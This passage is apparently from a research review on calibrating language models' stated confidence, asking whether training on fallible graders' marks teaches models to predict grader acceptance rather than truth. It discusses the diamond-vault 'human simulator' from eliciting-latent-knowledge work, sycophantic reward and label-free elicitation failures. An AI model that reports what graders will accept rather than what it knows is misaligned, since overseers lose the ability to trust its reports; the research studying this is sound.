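The combined reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Outside the training task, calibration error was about half the base model's but still high, at 21 points. The model also still assigned high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

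Damani and colleagues had prompted this model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error rose to 9 points on HotpotQA and 26 elsewhere. The model rewarded only for right answers barely improved when asked to write the same analysis, with errors of 34 and 39 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

If models have private self-knowledge, they should judge their own answers better than a separate classifier can. Damani and colleagues trained such a classifier from the same base model, using the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness. On the six other sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.68 for the model trained with the combined reward. But when they trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better on mathematics, at 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier and the combined-reward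 model were also judging different models' answers, so the comparison gives little support to either reading.

### When people supply the labels

The proof that p should equal q assumes that the training program marks answers correctly. If a person marks them instead, the reward depends on that person's mark. Let r be the chance that the person marks the answer as right. The expected penalty is then (p − r)² + r(1 − r), which is lowest when p = r.

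Suppose a model gives unpopular answers backed by good evidence, and 95% of them are right but graders accept only 30%. The model gets the best score by stating 30% confidence. Stating 95% would raise its average squared-error penalty by 0.42 (0.65²). The scoring rule works as designed, but it rewards the model for predicting whether graders will accept an answer.

This also applies when another model marks the answers. Xi and colleagues used Qwen3 32B to mark answers against a key, and checked 700 of its marks by hand. Marking errors should be rare on trivia with a key, but Tan, Lin and colleagues warn that noise in the marking could affect the confidence a model learns to state.

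Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that footage, the system must somehow represent the tampering, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong.

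The researchers would therefore like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They imagine adding a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the system's internal computation. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers truthfully in cases they can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator answers from what the system has inferred about the vault, so it reports that the diamond is gone. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that the diamond is safe.

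The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If the training labels contain no mistakes, both fit them perfectly, so the labels can't determine which one training will produce. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

When reporting confidence, a direct translator would give the probability that the answer is right, based on everything the model has learned, while a human simulator would give the probability that a person would accept it. These probabilities are nearly the same on trivia questions with a reliable answer key, so the good results of probe-based training and the Brier reward can't show which one the models learned to report.

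Nor does reading a base model's probabilities avoid the problem, since on a popular misconception they may already match the human simulator's answer.

### Can better labels rule out the human simulator?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider idealized systems that respond optimally to any change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system trained on those evaluations gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

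Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other material. If the training method doesn't favour any of several equally capable systems, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't show how often such training fails, and real models don't meet the theorems' ideal conditions.

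Friedl and colleagues give an example closer to everyday use. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to recognize faults or to predict what the engineer would notice. The difference appears only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict would then be confident that the code works, even if its activations contained signs of the fault.

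This is why the problem matters most when models know more than their graders. A grader can correct a model that states the wrong confidence on an easy question. But when a question is beyond the grader's ability, high stated confidence may mean only that the answer looks convincing, and the grader has no independent way to check.

Training may favour the direct translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. A model that already represents the truth may find it simpler to report it than to reproduce a grader's scattered errors. In earlier experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its mistakes. But systematic errors, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, are simple patterns too, so a model may also learn those. Krestnikov's small models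 showed a similar contrast between random and consistent errors.

### Training without trusting the graders

Some labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting models, for example, learned from how events turned out. A scoring rule applied to these outcomes rewards accurate estimates of what will happen, regardless of what people expected. However, many questions have no such outcome to check.

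*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tries to do without outside labels by using a base model to find a set of labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. On a gender-prediction task at which base models are much better than people, human labels were 60% accurate, while this method reached 80%, matching training with the correct labels. Prompting the model with the human labels did not bring out its full ability. This is direct evidence that a base model can hold information it would not reveal if it imitated its graders, although the evidence concerns accuracy rather than calibration.

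The method works only if the intended concept stands out to the model. When the researchers tested it on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, without telling the model about the preference, the method did no better than guessing.

Label-free methods can also pick up on features other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on base versions of Llama 3.1, along with methods that train on easy questions and are then applied to hard ones. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

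Human beliefs can pass a consistency test as well as the truth can, so a label-free method could also end up with a human simulator. Label-free methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods gave both about equally confident scores. Combining several predictors helped only in some cases. Such failures might go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers.

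Harris and colleagues kept the flawed labels but told the model about the flaw. They trained the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B to judge simple sums, with a reward that partly favored agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. It then accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

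The model learned to follow the description in six of nine training runs and stayed about as agreeable as before in the other three. The task was one-digit addition, and the researchers knew exactly how the reward was wrong. To use the method on questions beyond the graders' ability, someone would have to describe the graders' mistakes without being able to identify them.
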